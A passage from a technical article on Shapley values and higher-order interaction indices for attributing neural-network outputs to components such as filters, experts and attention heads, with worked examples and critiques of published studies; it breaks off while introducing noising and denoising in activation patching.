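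The Shapley value is useful to someone who wants to know how well a network withstands damage, or who plans to prune many components at once. It gives A and B a share of 5 each, even though each looks expendable when removed alone. But it gives very high failure rates as much weight as low ones. If components failed only 1 per cent of the time, B would add 10 only when A had failed, or 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 on average. Someone pruning the network also can't tell from a share of 5 that removing one of the pair has no effect and removing both lowers performance by 10.

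The defence does not work for a researcher who wants to know what produced the answer on this prompt. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility lies with the layer that acted or with the components that would have compensated for it, and v as defined so far cannot separate the two. We can separate them by redefining v so that every kept component is held at its activation from the intact run and no longer responds when others are missing. In the preemption case, B then stays at 0 and v(B) falls from 10 to 0, so A gets all 10. In the overdetermined case, B keeps writing 10, so A and B still get 5 each. Integrated gradients, applied directly to the activations of A and B, gives the same results, because a dormant backup's activation stays at its baseline.

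However, freezing the activations overstates the effect of removing A. With the reserve that restores 70 per cent, the frozen version predicts that the output will fall by 10, when it would actually fall by 3. Freezing also gives the reserve a share of zero, the same as a component that could never have helped.

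## What do interaction indices add, and why do they disagree?

With two components, v has four values, one for each subset, but the Shapley values are only two numbers. An interaction index adds a score for the pair. With more components, it can also score triples and larger sets, up to a maximum size called the order of the index. An index of order one scores only single components, as the Shapley value does.

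With two components, the simplest choice is to report the dividends. Each component's score is then its solo effect, and the pair's score is its interaction. The four invented cases look like this:

| Case | Shapley values | A alone | B alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gate | 5 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Either suffices | 5 and 5 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Cancelling | 0 and 0 | 10 | 10 | −20 |

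The pair score distinguishes all four cases, although the first three have the same Shapley values. It also removes the arbitrary equal split between a gate and its signal. The pair gets the whole 10 and neither component gets a solo effect, just as a researcher would see no effect from activating only one of them.

The pair score still doesn't show which component is the gate, though scores for several pairs can help a little. In the earlier example of a gate that controls three signals, the only non-zero dividends are 2, 3 and 5, for the three pairs that contain the gate. These scores are much clearer than a share of 5 for the gate, and they show which component the three pairs have in common. But that component need not be a gate. If a signal of 10 passes through three parallel gates of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the scores are the same, but the component in common is the signal.

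Like shares, these scores depend on the baseline and cannot tell overdetermination from preemption.

### Three ways to extend the Shapley value

With n components there are 2^n − 1 dividends, so a complete list is as long as the value function. An index of order two summarizes them with scores for single components and pairs, so it needs a rule for handling the dividends of larger sets. The three best-known indices use different rules.

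All three indices keep the linearity, symmetry and null player axioms, adapted to sets. For example, a set that contains a null player scores zero. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains that these axioms and efficiency together do not determine a unique index when the order exceeds one. Each index therefore needs a further condition.

The building block is the interaction of a pair while some set T of other components is active:

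δ(T) = v(T with both) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

In the earlier example with components A, B and C, the interaction between A and B was +9 with C at baseline and −3 with C active. For a larger set S, δ_S(T) is the corresponding alternating sum over all subsets of S.

Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced the Shapley interaction index in 1999. For a set S of s components, it is

score of S = Σ [t! (n − t − s)! / (n − s + 1)!] × δ_S(T)

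The sum runs over every set T of components outside S, and t is the size of T. Each term is the interaction among the members of S when the components in T are active. Its weight is the probability that exactly those components come before S when S is treated as a single player and all the players are put in random order. For A and B, the component C is equally likely to come before or after the pair, so the score is the average of +9 and −3, which is 3.

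The extra condition here, the recursive axiom, requires a pair's score to equal one member's Shapley value when the other is always active, minus its Shapley value when the other is always at baseline. A's Shapley value is 7 if B is always active and 4 if B is always at baseline, so the pair's score is again 3. This difference is useful, but the index does not satisfy efficiency. Its scores for single components are the ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to the whole output, and the pair scores are extra. For the gate and its signal, the scores are 5, 5 and 10, a total of 20 for an output of 10.

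Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, restore efficiency by dropping the recursive axiom. In an index of order k, any set smaller than k gets its own dividend. A set of exactly k components gets

score of S = (k/n) Σ δ_S(T) / C(n − 1, t)

where C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from n − 1. The calculation again puts the components in a random order, but without fusing any of them, and measures the interaction with only those components active that come before every member of S.

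Dhamdhere and colleagues replace the recursive axiom with an interaction distribution axiom, under which the dividend of a set with more than k members can go only to sets of size k. Their index is named after the Taylor series, which approximates a function from its derivatives at one point. The lower-order scores correspond to derivatives at the baseline, and the scores of order k divide up the remainder.

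Faith-Shap treats the scores as a prediction of v. To predict the output for a set, we add up the scores of every single component and every pair inside it, and of larger subsets if the order allows them. Faith-Shap chooses the scores that minimise the weighted squared error of these predictions, with no error allowed for v(none) or v(all). A set of s components has the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

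which is the weighting that Lundberg and Lee used to estimate ordinary Shapley values. Tsai and colleagues prove that, among indices defined by a weighted fit of this kind, only Faith-Shap satisfies all four of the Shapley axioms extended to sets.

| Index | Efficient? | Extra condition | Score of a single component at order two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | No | Recursive axiom | Its Shapley value |
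| Shapley-Taylor | Yes | Interaction distribution | Its effect with all others at baseline |
| Faith-Shap | Yes | Best weighted fit to v | A coefficient in the fit |

With only two components, the order-two Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap indices both equal the dividends, which are 0 for the gate, 0 for the signal and 10 for the pair.

### A product of three components

The indices begin to differ when the output is a product of three components, each with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0. The output is 1 if all three are active and 0 otherwise, so the only nonzero dividend is the triple's, which is 1. An index of order two has no score for a triple.

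Two components interact by 1 if the third is active and by 0 if it is not. The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as one unit and averages this interaction over all orders. The third component comes before the pair in half of the orders, so each pair's index is 1/2.

In Shapley-Taylor, the third component has to come before both members of the pair. This happens in a third of the orderings, so each pair scores 1/3. The solo effects are zero, and the three pair scores sum to 1.

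For Faith-Shap, symmetry means that we need only two numbers, e for each single component and p for each pair. Efficiency requires 3e + 3p = 1, so p = 1/3 − e. The prediction is e for a set of one component and 2e + p = e + 1/3 for a set of two, while the true output is 0 in both cases. With three components, all these sets have the same weight, so the best fit minimises

e² + (e + 1/3)²

The minimum is at e = −1/6, which makes p = 1/2. The predictions are then 1/6 too low for sets of one and 1/6 too high for sets of two.

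A fourth index produces the same numbers by another route. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, define n-Shapley values, where n stands for the order. The largest sets keep their Shapley interaction scores, and the index adjusts the scores of smaller sets to restore efficiency. At order two, a component's score is its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pair scores, which here is 1/3 − ½(1/2 + 1/2) = −1/6. Higher orders need further corrections, with coefficients known as Bernoulli numbers. A product of four components shows that n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap are different indices:

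| Index of order two | Three factors: single | Three factors: pair | Four factors: single | Four factors: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| n-Shapley | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/3 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/5 | 3/10 |

A negative score is easy to misread as a sign that a component lowers the output, which no component of these products ever does. In Faith-Shap, the negative score offsets pair scores that are too high for small sets. Shapley-Taylor correctly gives solo effects of zero, but it predicts an output of 1/3 for two active components, when the true output is 0. Its total squared error over the six partial sets is 1/3, twice that of Faith-Shap.

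Dhamdhere and colleagues count negative scores of this kind against the Shapley interaction index. In their example, three components each add 1 and all three together add a further c. Correcting the Shapley values for the pair scores, as n-Shapley values do, gives each component 1 − c/6, which is negative for any c above 6 even though each component adds 1 by itself. (They print 1 − c/3, but with that figure the scores would not sum to 3 + c.)

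### Why limiting the order makes them differ

The size of a pair's interaction can depend on which other components are active, and each index averages over those contexts in its own way. Suppose every other component is active independently with probability x. Each index takes the pair's expected interaction at x and averages it over all x from 0 to 1, with these weights at order two:

- Shapley interaction index: 1, so every x counts equally.
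- Shapley-Taylor: 2(1 − x), which favours contexts where most other components are at baseline.
- Faith-Shap: 6x(1 − x), which favours contexts where about half are active.

In the product of three, the expected interaction at x is x, because the pair interacts only if the third component is active. The three averages are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the product of four, the expected interaction is x², and the averages are 1/3, 1/6 and 3/10, as in the table. If a pair's interaction is the same in every context, the weights make no difference and all the indices give it the same score.

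An appendix to *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* shows that n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all have the same form. A set's score is its own dividend plus a fraction of the dividend of each set that contains it and exceeds the index's size limit. The indices differ only in these fractions. At order two, each pair in a triple gets 1/3 of the triple's dividend in Shapley-Taylor and 1/2 in the other two, while each single component gets 0 in Shapley-Taylor and −1/6 in the others.

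In the earlier example, A, B and C had no solo effects, their pairs had dividends of 9, 8 and 7, and the triple had −12. The scores at order two are

| Index | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Faith-Shap and n-Shapley | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |

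No component adds anything by itself, but someone who read Faith-Shap's single scores as solo effects would conclude that each adds 2. At order three, the last two rows would both become the dividends, and the disagreement would disappear.

The contrast is sharper for a majority vote, where the output is 1 if at least two of three components are active. Dhamdhere and colleagues find that Shapley-Taylor gives 1/3 to each pair and nothing to single components, and they conclude that majority functions consist entirely of interaction. Faith-Shap of order two also gives scores that sum to 1, but it assigns 1/3 to each single component and nothing to any pair, the same scores it would give if each component added 1/3 to the output regardless of the others.

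In a three-voter majority vote, two voters interact by +1 when the third is at baseline, because both are needed, and by −1 when the third is active, because either suffices. Faith-Shap and the Shapley interaction index weight these two cases equally and give a score of zero, so a signed pair score can hide both synergy and redundancy. Shapley-Taylor gives the baseline case twice the weight of the active case.

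Tsai and colleagues give an example that is just as awkward for Shapley-Taylor. Eleven people share a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, but every pair reduces the result by 0.2. Eleven people form 55 pairs, so the full group produces 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. Shapley-Taylor of order two gives zero to every person and every pair, although any group of two to ten people produces a positive result. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 to each person and −0.191 to each pair, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to build the example.

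This is a fair criticism of Shapley-Taylor as a summary of v, though the example favours Faith-Shap. Except for groups of one, the example's output is exactly a sum of single and pair terms, which is the form Faith-Shap fits. The Shapley-Taylor solo effects also have a practical problem in networks. In a model with 234 components (attention heads and MLP blocks), each solo effect describes one component while the other 233 are at their baseline, which is a poor guide to what that component does in the intact model.

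Limiting the order also brings back a problem that pair scores seemed to solve. Suppose a gate of 1 and a signal of 10 have a pair score of 10, and a researcher redescribes the gate as a product of two factors. The 10 is now an interaction among three causes. Shapley-Taylor of order two divides it into three pair scores of 3.33, including one for the two factors of the gate, although the network has not changed.

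### When all the indices agree

Bordt and von Luxburg use generalised additive models to describe when an index is exact. A generalised additive model of order one is a sum of functions that each depend on a single variable and can have any shape. A model of order two can also include functions of two variables, and so on.

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a model is additive in this sense at some order, then n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of that order all return the model's own terms. The result requires either a value function that sets absent inputs by intervention or inputs that are statistically independent. At order one, ordinary Shapley values are therefore exact for a model without interactions, however nonlinear its functions are. Similarly, for components on a single prompt, the indices agree with one another and with the dividends if every dividend above the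 chosen order is zero.

A researcher can check for interactions among three or more components by comparing order-two Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap on the same v. If the two indices differ, at least one such interaction exists. Agreement is weaker evidence that none exists, since the dividends of larger coalitions can cancel.

Bordt and von Luxburg point out that different functions can have the same scores at any order below the number of inputs, so low-order scores can't fully identify a model. At the highest order, the scores are the dividends, which give one way of writing the model as a sum. Every such way of writing it corresponds to some value function v, so the choice of v determines how the model divides into solo effects and interactions.

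A simple mechanism can produce a long list of interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the average size of the interactions in several kinds of classifier and found that it was very high for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training examples. Redundant components also produce many interactions. If any one of ten components is enough to produce the full output of 10, every set with an odd number of them has a dividend of +10 and every set with an even number has −10, so this simple mechanism has 1,023 non-zero dividends. The order-two Shapley-Taylor index gives a shorter list, with 10 for each component and −2 for each of the 45 pairs, but it understates the overlap between two components when the others are missing, which is −10.

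### Integrated Hessians and the distribution of synergy

Integrated gradients also has an extension to pairs. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced Integrated Hessians, which applies integrated gradients twice. The first application gives component i a share, which is itself a function of all the activations. The second divides that share among the components. The part of i's share that goes to j, plus the part of j's share that goes to i, is the pair's score:

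score of i and j = 2(xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ st [∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ at x′ + st(x − x′)] ds dt

The second derivative measures how fast i's gradient changes as j changes. For the product of a gate g and a signal a with zero baselines, it equals 1 everywhere, and the double integral of st is ¼, so the pair gets ½ga and each single score gets ¼ga. With a gate of 1 and a signal of 10, the pair gets 5 and each component gets 2.5, although neither component has any effect alone. The scores add up to the correct total, but the single scores come from splitting the product in half twice.

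Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, treat this as a defect. To fix it, they require that an effect stay with the set that produces it if it involves no more components than the index's order. Their augmented version first gives every single component and pair its own dividend, then uses Integrated Hessians only for effects that involve three or more components. The gate and the signal then get 0 each, and their pair gets 10. A product of three factors must still be divided, with 2/9 going to each pair and 1/9 to each single component. These scores also differ from those of the other indices.

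The repair loses some information. For g × a², the original method gives 4/9 of the output to the pair, 1/9 to g and 4/9 to a, so the scores reflect the output's steeper response to a. The augmented version gives everything to the pair, which hides that difference.

The same paper gives the clearest explanation of why there are so many indices. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call a dividend that varies with the activations a synergy, and they describe every interaction method as a rule for distributing synergies. The axioms limit where each synergy can go. Completeness requires the rule to distribute each synergy in full, and the null player axiom confines it to subsets of the components that produced it. If a synergy involves more components than the index's maximum set size, the interaction distribution axiom restricts it to sets of that maximum size. Linearity makes each subset's final score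 the sum of the shares it receives.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also show that a gradient method that satisfies linearity and a continuity condition is determined by how it divides products of powers, such as g × a². So choosing between such methods means choosing how to divide a product, which is the same problem as with the gate and signal. They conclude that researchers have to choose a method to suit their goal. Their analysis supports this, because a triple's dividend doesn't determine how much of it each pair should receive.

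### What pair scores find, and what they cost

Some evidence that pair scores pick up real structure comes from a model's input words. Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap to BERT, a language model that rated film reviews as positive or negative. In a review that included "Never forgot this movie", both "Never" and "forgot" had negative scores, but the pair scored +0.818. A reader who saw only the single-word scores would think that both words counted against the film.

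*Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025) scores pairs of tokens in GPT-2 and BERT with a measure based on the Shapley-Taylor index. Tokens from the same multiword expression interacted more strongly than other pairs at the same distance, and tokens in idioms whose meaning differs from that of their words interacted more strongly than those in ordinary fixed phrases. However, each score is the length of a vector of interactions over many outputs, which discards the sign. The scores therefore show how far the effects of two tokens depart from a simple sum, but not whether the tokens reinforce or duplicate each other.

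A short text has few pairs, whereas a model has a great many. For the two models whose heads and MLP blocks Li and Subramani counted, the numbers are

| Model | Heads and MLP blocks | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 234 | 27,261 | 2,108,184 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,188 | 705,078 | 278,740,836 |

A layer-by-layer search does not avoid the problem, because gates and signals can be in different layers. With 229,376 MLP neurons, the smallest number in that study, there are about 26 billion pairs.

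Measuring every pair's dividend in Gemma 2 2B takes 27,496 runs per prompt: one for v(none), one for each component and one for each pair. These runs measure each pair only with every other component at baseline. Faith-Shap of order two has about as many unknown scores, so fitting it by ordinary least squares takes at least about as many runs. Fewer runs can be enough if most pairs do not interact and the fit penalises nonzero scores.

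Tsai and colleagues used a fit of that kind in tests on 15-word reviews and bank marketing records with 17 inputs. They counted how many runs each index needed before the average squared error of its pair scores fell below 0.001.

| Index | Reviews | Bank records |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction | 3,960 | 10,422 |

The saving is substantial, but some of it may come from the estimation method rather than the index, since the other two indices were estimated by sampling random orders. The tests also covered only 105 and 136 pairs.

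Higher-order interactions are more numerous and also harder to estimate. An interaction among k components combines 2^k values of v. If these values have independent errors of the same size, the error of a two-way interaction is twice that of a single value, and the error of a seven-way interaction is about 11 times as large. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with artificial functions and up to a million samples for each value of v. They could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, but they could only detect a seven-way interaction, not measure it precisely. Using too few samples also produced false lower-order interactions. This sampling error arises when v is an average over many baselines. Using a single baseline prompt avoids it, but the scores then apply only to that baseline.

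Dhamdhere and colleagues reduced the computation by first using integrated gradients to choose a small set of influential inputs, then scoring interactions only within that set. This would be risky for components, because integrated gradients on their activations would discard dormant backups and signals behind a gate that stays closed, so the method would miss any interactions involving them.

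## What has been found by computing Shapley values for real components?

Biologists and neuroscientists used Shapley values on real systems well before anyone applied them to deep networks. When they removed one gene or one group of neurons at a time, often nothing happened, because another part could do the same job. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) therefore proposed removing many combinations of parts and averaging each part's marginal contributions. The paper tried this on a model of the neurons that control swimming in the lamprey, an eel-like fish, and on experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of cats' brains by cooling them.

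### Genes and worm neurons

Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, applied the method to five genes that help yeast survive ultraviolet light. The value function was the yeast's survival rate relative to normal yeast, and each gene's baseline was its deletion. They had results for 21 of the 32 possible combinations and used a regression model to predict the rest. The model explained 79.6 per cent of the variance in experiments they had not used to fit it.

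They also fitted a compact formula, in which each gene is 1 if intact and 0 if deleted:

survival = RAD18 × (0.26 REV3 + 0.17 RAD24 + 0.12 ELG1 + 0.20 REV3 × RAD24 + 0.15 REV3 × ELG1 + 0.10 RAD24 × ELG1)

The coefficients are dividends. RAD18 multiplies all of them, so it acts as a gate. Splitting each dividend equally among its genes gives these shares:

| Gene | Shapley share | Loss if deleted alone |
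|---|---|---|
| RAD18 | 0.425 | 1.00 |
| REV3 | 0.247 | 0.61 |
| RAD24 | 0.185 | 0.47 |
| ELG1 | 0.143 | 0.37 |

The ranking is sensible, but the formula predicts that none of the yeast would survive without RAD18, while someone who saw only the shares might expect more than half to survive. The paper's most interesting biological hypothesis also came from the joint terms. REV3 encodes an enzyme that copies DNA. RAD24 and ELG1 still help when REV3 is missing, so Kaufman and colleagues proposed that at least one other copying enzyme takes part in the repair.

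Their second example used eight pairs of sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Other researchers had destroyed different combinations of these neurons with a laser and measured how well the worms moved towards attractive chemicals. The data covered 31 of the 256 possible combinations, so a regression model predicted the other 225. One pair, called ASE, had the largest share for every chemical. Another, ASH, had a negative share, and the two pairs interacted negatively for three of the four chemicals.

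The method is still in use. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022) applied it to all the neurons and connections of an artificial network. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* (2025) divided credit among 150 brain areas and one extra player for the rest of the brain.

### Filters in an image classifier

Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou brought Shapley values to a much larger network in *Neuron Shapley*. Their components were the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. A filter looks for the same pattern all over an image. The baseline was the filter's mean output, and the value function was the network's accuracy on a batch of images. Sampling complete orders of so many filters would have taken too long, so they used two shortcuts:

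1. Put the filters in a random order and remove them one at a time from the intact network, recording each change in accuracy.
2. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, stop and count the remaining filters as having no effect in this order.
3. Calculate a confidence interval for each filter's average effect.
4. In later orders, measure only the filters whose interval still contains the 100th-largest score.

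The last step concentrates the computation on filters whose place in the top 100 is still uncertain. In a smaller network with 2,976 filters, it reduced the number of samples for most filters from about 100,000 to fewer than 10,000, and the ranking hardly changed. Stopping early reduced the computation by about another factor of ten. Because of early stopping, the scores mostly reflect a filter's effect while the network still works, although the Shapley formula puts half of its weight on sets in which most components are missing.

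The top-ranked filters turned out to be very important:

| Filters removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 20 at random | No change |
| Top 10 | 38% |
| Top 20 | 8% |

Removing the top 30 reduced accuracy to chance. With filters ranked by conductance, it took about twice as many removals to do similar damage.

The scores could also guide repairs to a network. Ghorbani and Zou computed them for a network that identified gender from photographs. The value function was the network's accuracy on a set of faces balanced by gender and race. Removing the filters with the most negative scores raised accuracy on black women's faces from 54.7 to 81.9 per cent. In another test, on Inception-v3, the value function measured how well altered images fooled the network. The filters' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with their scores for ordinary accuracy, so a filter's importance depended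 heavily on the output measure.

These results show that the ranking is useful, but a removal test can't establish whether credit is split correctly between components that interact. Suppose a gate and its signal together produce 10 and an independent component adds 3. The Shapley value gives the gate and the signal 5 each, so removing the two top-ranked components removes both and lowers the output by 10. If a rule instead gave all 10 to either the gate or the signal, the top two would be that component and the independent one, and removing them would lower the output by 13. The test therefore gives both lopsided splits the same score, which is higher than the score for the equal split.

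*Neuron Shapley* gives an example of an interaction that a ranking would miss. Two neurons help the network when both are present or both are absent, and harm it when only one is present. This is the earlier cancelling case with the outputs reversed, so both neurons get a share of zero and would rank among the idle ones, although the paper presents the example as one that the Shapley formula takes into account.

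### Experts in a language model

*Who Does What in Deep Learning* applied the lesion method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers and eight experts per layer. An expert is an MLP block that processes only some of the tokens. In each layer, a small network called the router selects two experts for each token and weights their outputs.

The components were the 256 experts, and the researchers removed an expert by leaving its output out of the calculation. The value functions were the model's scores on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. For example, the addition task used 30 pairs of seven-digit numbers and gave partial credit for answers with some correct digits. The researchers sampled 1,000 orders, which took just under nine days on one Nvidia A100 processor. At that sample size, the standard error of an expert's share is about 3 per cent of the standard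 deviation of its marginal contributions.

The researchers then removed experts according to their arithmetic scores and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The intact model solved about 65 per cent of them.

| Experts removed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lowest-ranked 1 | Slight increase |
| Lowest-ranked 5 | Average drop of 4% |
| Lowest-ranked 70 | Drop of 14% |
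| One high-ranked expert | About the same drop as for the lowest 70 |
| Highest-ranked 40 | Accuracy falls to zero |

This is a stronger test than Ghorbani and Zou's main one because the word problems differ from the sums used to compute the scores. However, it compares the experts at the top of the ranking only with those at the bottom, so it doesn't show that nine days of sampling produced a better ranking than removing each expert once, which would take 256 removals.

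The router is a gate, since it multiplies each expert's output by a weight and gives most experts a weight of zero. It was not one of the components, so all the credit went to the experts. A low share could therefore mean that an expert performs poorly or that the router rarely selects it. Removing the lowest-ranked expert improved accuracy, and the researchers suggested that the router had been selecting it at the wrong times. That is plausible, but the share would be just as low if the expert were poor at every task. Adding the router as a component, with a baseline of zero, would also change the experts' shares. If the experts' effects in a layer added up, the router would receive half of that layer's credit, as in the earlier example of one gate with many signals.

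One expert in an early layer was important for every task. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16 per cent from 87.8 per cent, while removing all seven other experts in its layer made no significant difference. The researchers acknowledge that individual shares can't show whether two units depend on each other or duplicate each other's work, and they suggest scoring pairs next.

They also studied a network that generates faces, computing the share of each of its 1,987 filters in every pixel. When they removed a group of filters that contributed to teeth, the network produced a smile with closed lips rather than a face with a hole in it. The shares correctly identified which filters were producing the teeth but did not show what would replace them.

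### Queries, keys and values

Saurez and colleagues could compute exact Shapley values for the query, key and value of an attention head from the eight runs described earlier, which mix an original prompt with a contrasting one. To define v, they ran the right and wrong answers through the model by themselves and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction that separates the two answers. v measured how far the head's output at the last token pointed in that direction.

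The heads in GPT-2 small that got most of their credit through the query are known as name movers, and those that got most of theirs through the key are known as S-inhibition heads. Saurez and colleagues show this in a triangular plot where heads with similar roles lie close together, but don't give the shares as numbers.

The value function limits what we can conclude about the S-inhibition heads. They work largely by changing the queries of the name movers, as earlier patching experiments found, but v counts only what a head writes directly towards the answer. The key's large share may therefore apply to only a minor part of what these heads do.

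For the name movers, a large query share does not necessarily mean that the query matters most to what the head does, because a head's value gets almost no credit if it barely differs between the prompts. An idealised name mover illustrates how much the contrasting prompt matters. On the prompt "After Mary and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a bottle to", its query rules out the repeated name, its keys mark where each name is, and its values hold the names to copy. Copying "Mary" scores +10 and copying "Bob" scores −10.

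One reasonable contrasting prompt changes only the repeated name: "After Mary and Bob went to the store. Mary gave a bottle to". Another swaps the names throughout: "After Bob and Mary went to the store. Mary gave a bottle to". In both, the right answer becomes "Bob".

| Taken from the original prompt | v, only the repeated name changed | v, names swapped throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −10 | −10 |
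| Query | +10 | +10 |
| Key | −10 | +10 |
| Value | −10 | +10 |
| Query and key | +10 | −10 |
| Query and value | +10 | −10 |
| Key and value | −10 | −10 |
| All three | +10 | +10 |
| **Shapley shares (query, key, value)** | 20, 0, 0 | 6.67, 6.67, 6.67 |

The first contrasting prompt leaves the keys and values at the two names unchanged, so only the query can make a difference. With the second, the query, keys and values all differ, and changing any one of them reverses the head's choice. For instance, if only the value comes from the second prompt, the head still attends to the first name, but the value there now holds "Bob".

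The head works the same way in both columns, so the difference in shares comes entirely from the contrasting prompt. Saurez and colleagues' result is still useful for tracing differences, since it suggests that the difference in the name movers' output between the two prompts came mainly through the query. It doesn't show how a head's work divides between selecting where to attend and supplying what it copies.

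Saurez and colleagues also use the shares to weight the links between heads when they search for the part of the model that performs a task. On the name task in GPT-2 small, their circuit had an error score of 0.06, compared with 0.03 for two gradient-based methods. This is respectable, but the score reflects the whole procedure, so it is only weak evidence for the division among query, key and value.

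### A pruning score without the model's output

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, prunes heads using an approximate Shapley value that includes only the dividends of single heads and pairs. Bouchaffra records which positions each head attends to most strongly on each of 500 mathematics problems from GSM8K. The value of a set of heads is the joint entropy of their records, which measures how much the combined pattern varies from problem to problem. Computing this value does not require removing heads, so it needs no baseline. However, it does not measure the heads' effect on the model's output, so a head could get a high score without affecting any answer.

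A head's score is its own entropy plus half of its mutual information with each other head in its layer. Mutual information measures the overlap between two records:

mutual information = entropy of A + entropy of B − joint entropy of A and B

Bouchaffra's method has a sign error. A pair's dividend is v(both) − v(A) − v(B), which in this game equals *minus* the mutual information. Bouchaffra gives the correct general formula for dividends but then adds the mutual information, so overlap with other heads raises a head's score instead of lowering it. If two heads have identical records with an entropy of 6, their Shapley values are 3 each, but this method gives 9 each.

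In the first layer of BERT, nearly every pair of heads has a mutual information of 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500 and the highest value that 500 examples can produce. Bouchaffra interprets this as uniform redundancy, but any two heads would reach this value if each head's record were different for every example, whether or not the heads did similar work.

Stopping at pairs would also fail in this case, even with the right sign. If all 12 heads in the layer reach the ceiling, the results are

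| Score | Value for each head |
|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 0.52 |
| Single heads and pairs, correct sign | −28.0 |
| Bouchaffra's formula | 40.4 |

Leaving out the larger sets gives a meaningless total because, as shown earlier, the dividends of redundant components alternate in sign.

Even so, the scores worked fairly well for pruning. Bouchaffra used them to remove a fifth of GPT-2's heads and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity rose from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 after random pruning. Random pruning sometimes did better when 12 per cent of heads or fewer were removed. The ranking may have beaten chance despite the wrong shares because the formula gives each head a fixed multiple of its own entropy when the other heads in its layer are at the ceiling. The test may show only that heads with unvarying attention are relatively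 safe to remove.

### Interactions between attention heads

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured interactions between attention heads by their effect on the model's answers. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads each. Each experiment covered three layers, or 96 heads. The baseline was zero, and v was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. Evaluating 5,000 random sets of heads took about two and a half hours.

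Testing every possible interaction among 96 heads is infeasible, so Butler and colleagues fitted a set of decision trees to the 5,000 results and extracted the main interactions from the trees. This works best when an interaction among many components comes with interactions among smaller groups of those components. They confirmed this pattern for words and image patches but did not test it separately for heads. The fitted function can be converted into Shapley values or any of the interaction indices described earlier.

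They used it to choose which heads to keep, then measured accuracy on held-out questions. It beat a purely additive fit at every pruning level they tested, in early, middle and late layers. It also beat the best of 5,000 random choices of heads.

Accounting for interactions can help us choose which components to keep. Suppose a gate and its signal produce 10 only when both are present, an independent component adds 6, and we can keep only two of the three. Their Shapley values are 5, 5 and 6, so if we keep the two highest-ranked components, we get the independent component and one half of the pair, and the output is 6. Keeping the gate and the signal would give 10. The ranking fails here because each half of the pair is credited with 5 but produces nothing without the other. Butler and colleagues' result is good evidence that interactions between heads matter in practice when many heads are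 missing, since a typical random set leaves out about half of them.

Butler and colleagues also found that interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in the later layers. The size of these interactions may partly depend on how the experiment removes heads. After setting some heads in a layer to zero, they scale up the outputs of the rest to compensate, doubling them if half the heads remain.

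This scaling makes heads interact even if their outputs simply add. Suppose a layer has two heads that contribute 4 and 6. Keeping only the first gives 8, keeping only the second gives 12, and keeping both gives 10. If the output with neither is 0, the interaction is 10 − 8 − 12 + 0 = −10. Without the scaling, it would be zero. Using accuracy as the output can also create interactions, because an answer changes from wrong to right only when the evidence for the right answer passes a threshold. Both effects can occur at any depth, so neither obviously explains the increase in later layers, but they make it hard to tell how much of the measured interaction comes from the network itself.

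## How strongly do components interact when language models are patched?

Butler and colleagues set some heads to zero and scaled up the others, which can create interactions that the network does not have. Activation patching needs no such scaling, because every component has an activation from a real prompt. The results of patching in the two possible directions differ by exactly the interaction between the patched component and the rest of the model.

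### Noising and denoising

Both directions need a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. In noising, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but gives one component its activation from the corrupted prompt. The noising effect is the amount by which the output falls. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and gives one component its clean activation. The denoising effect is the amount by which the output rises. If we treat the component and the rest of the model as two players,

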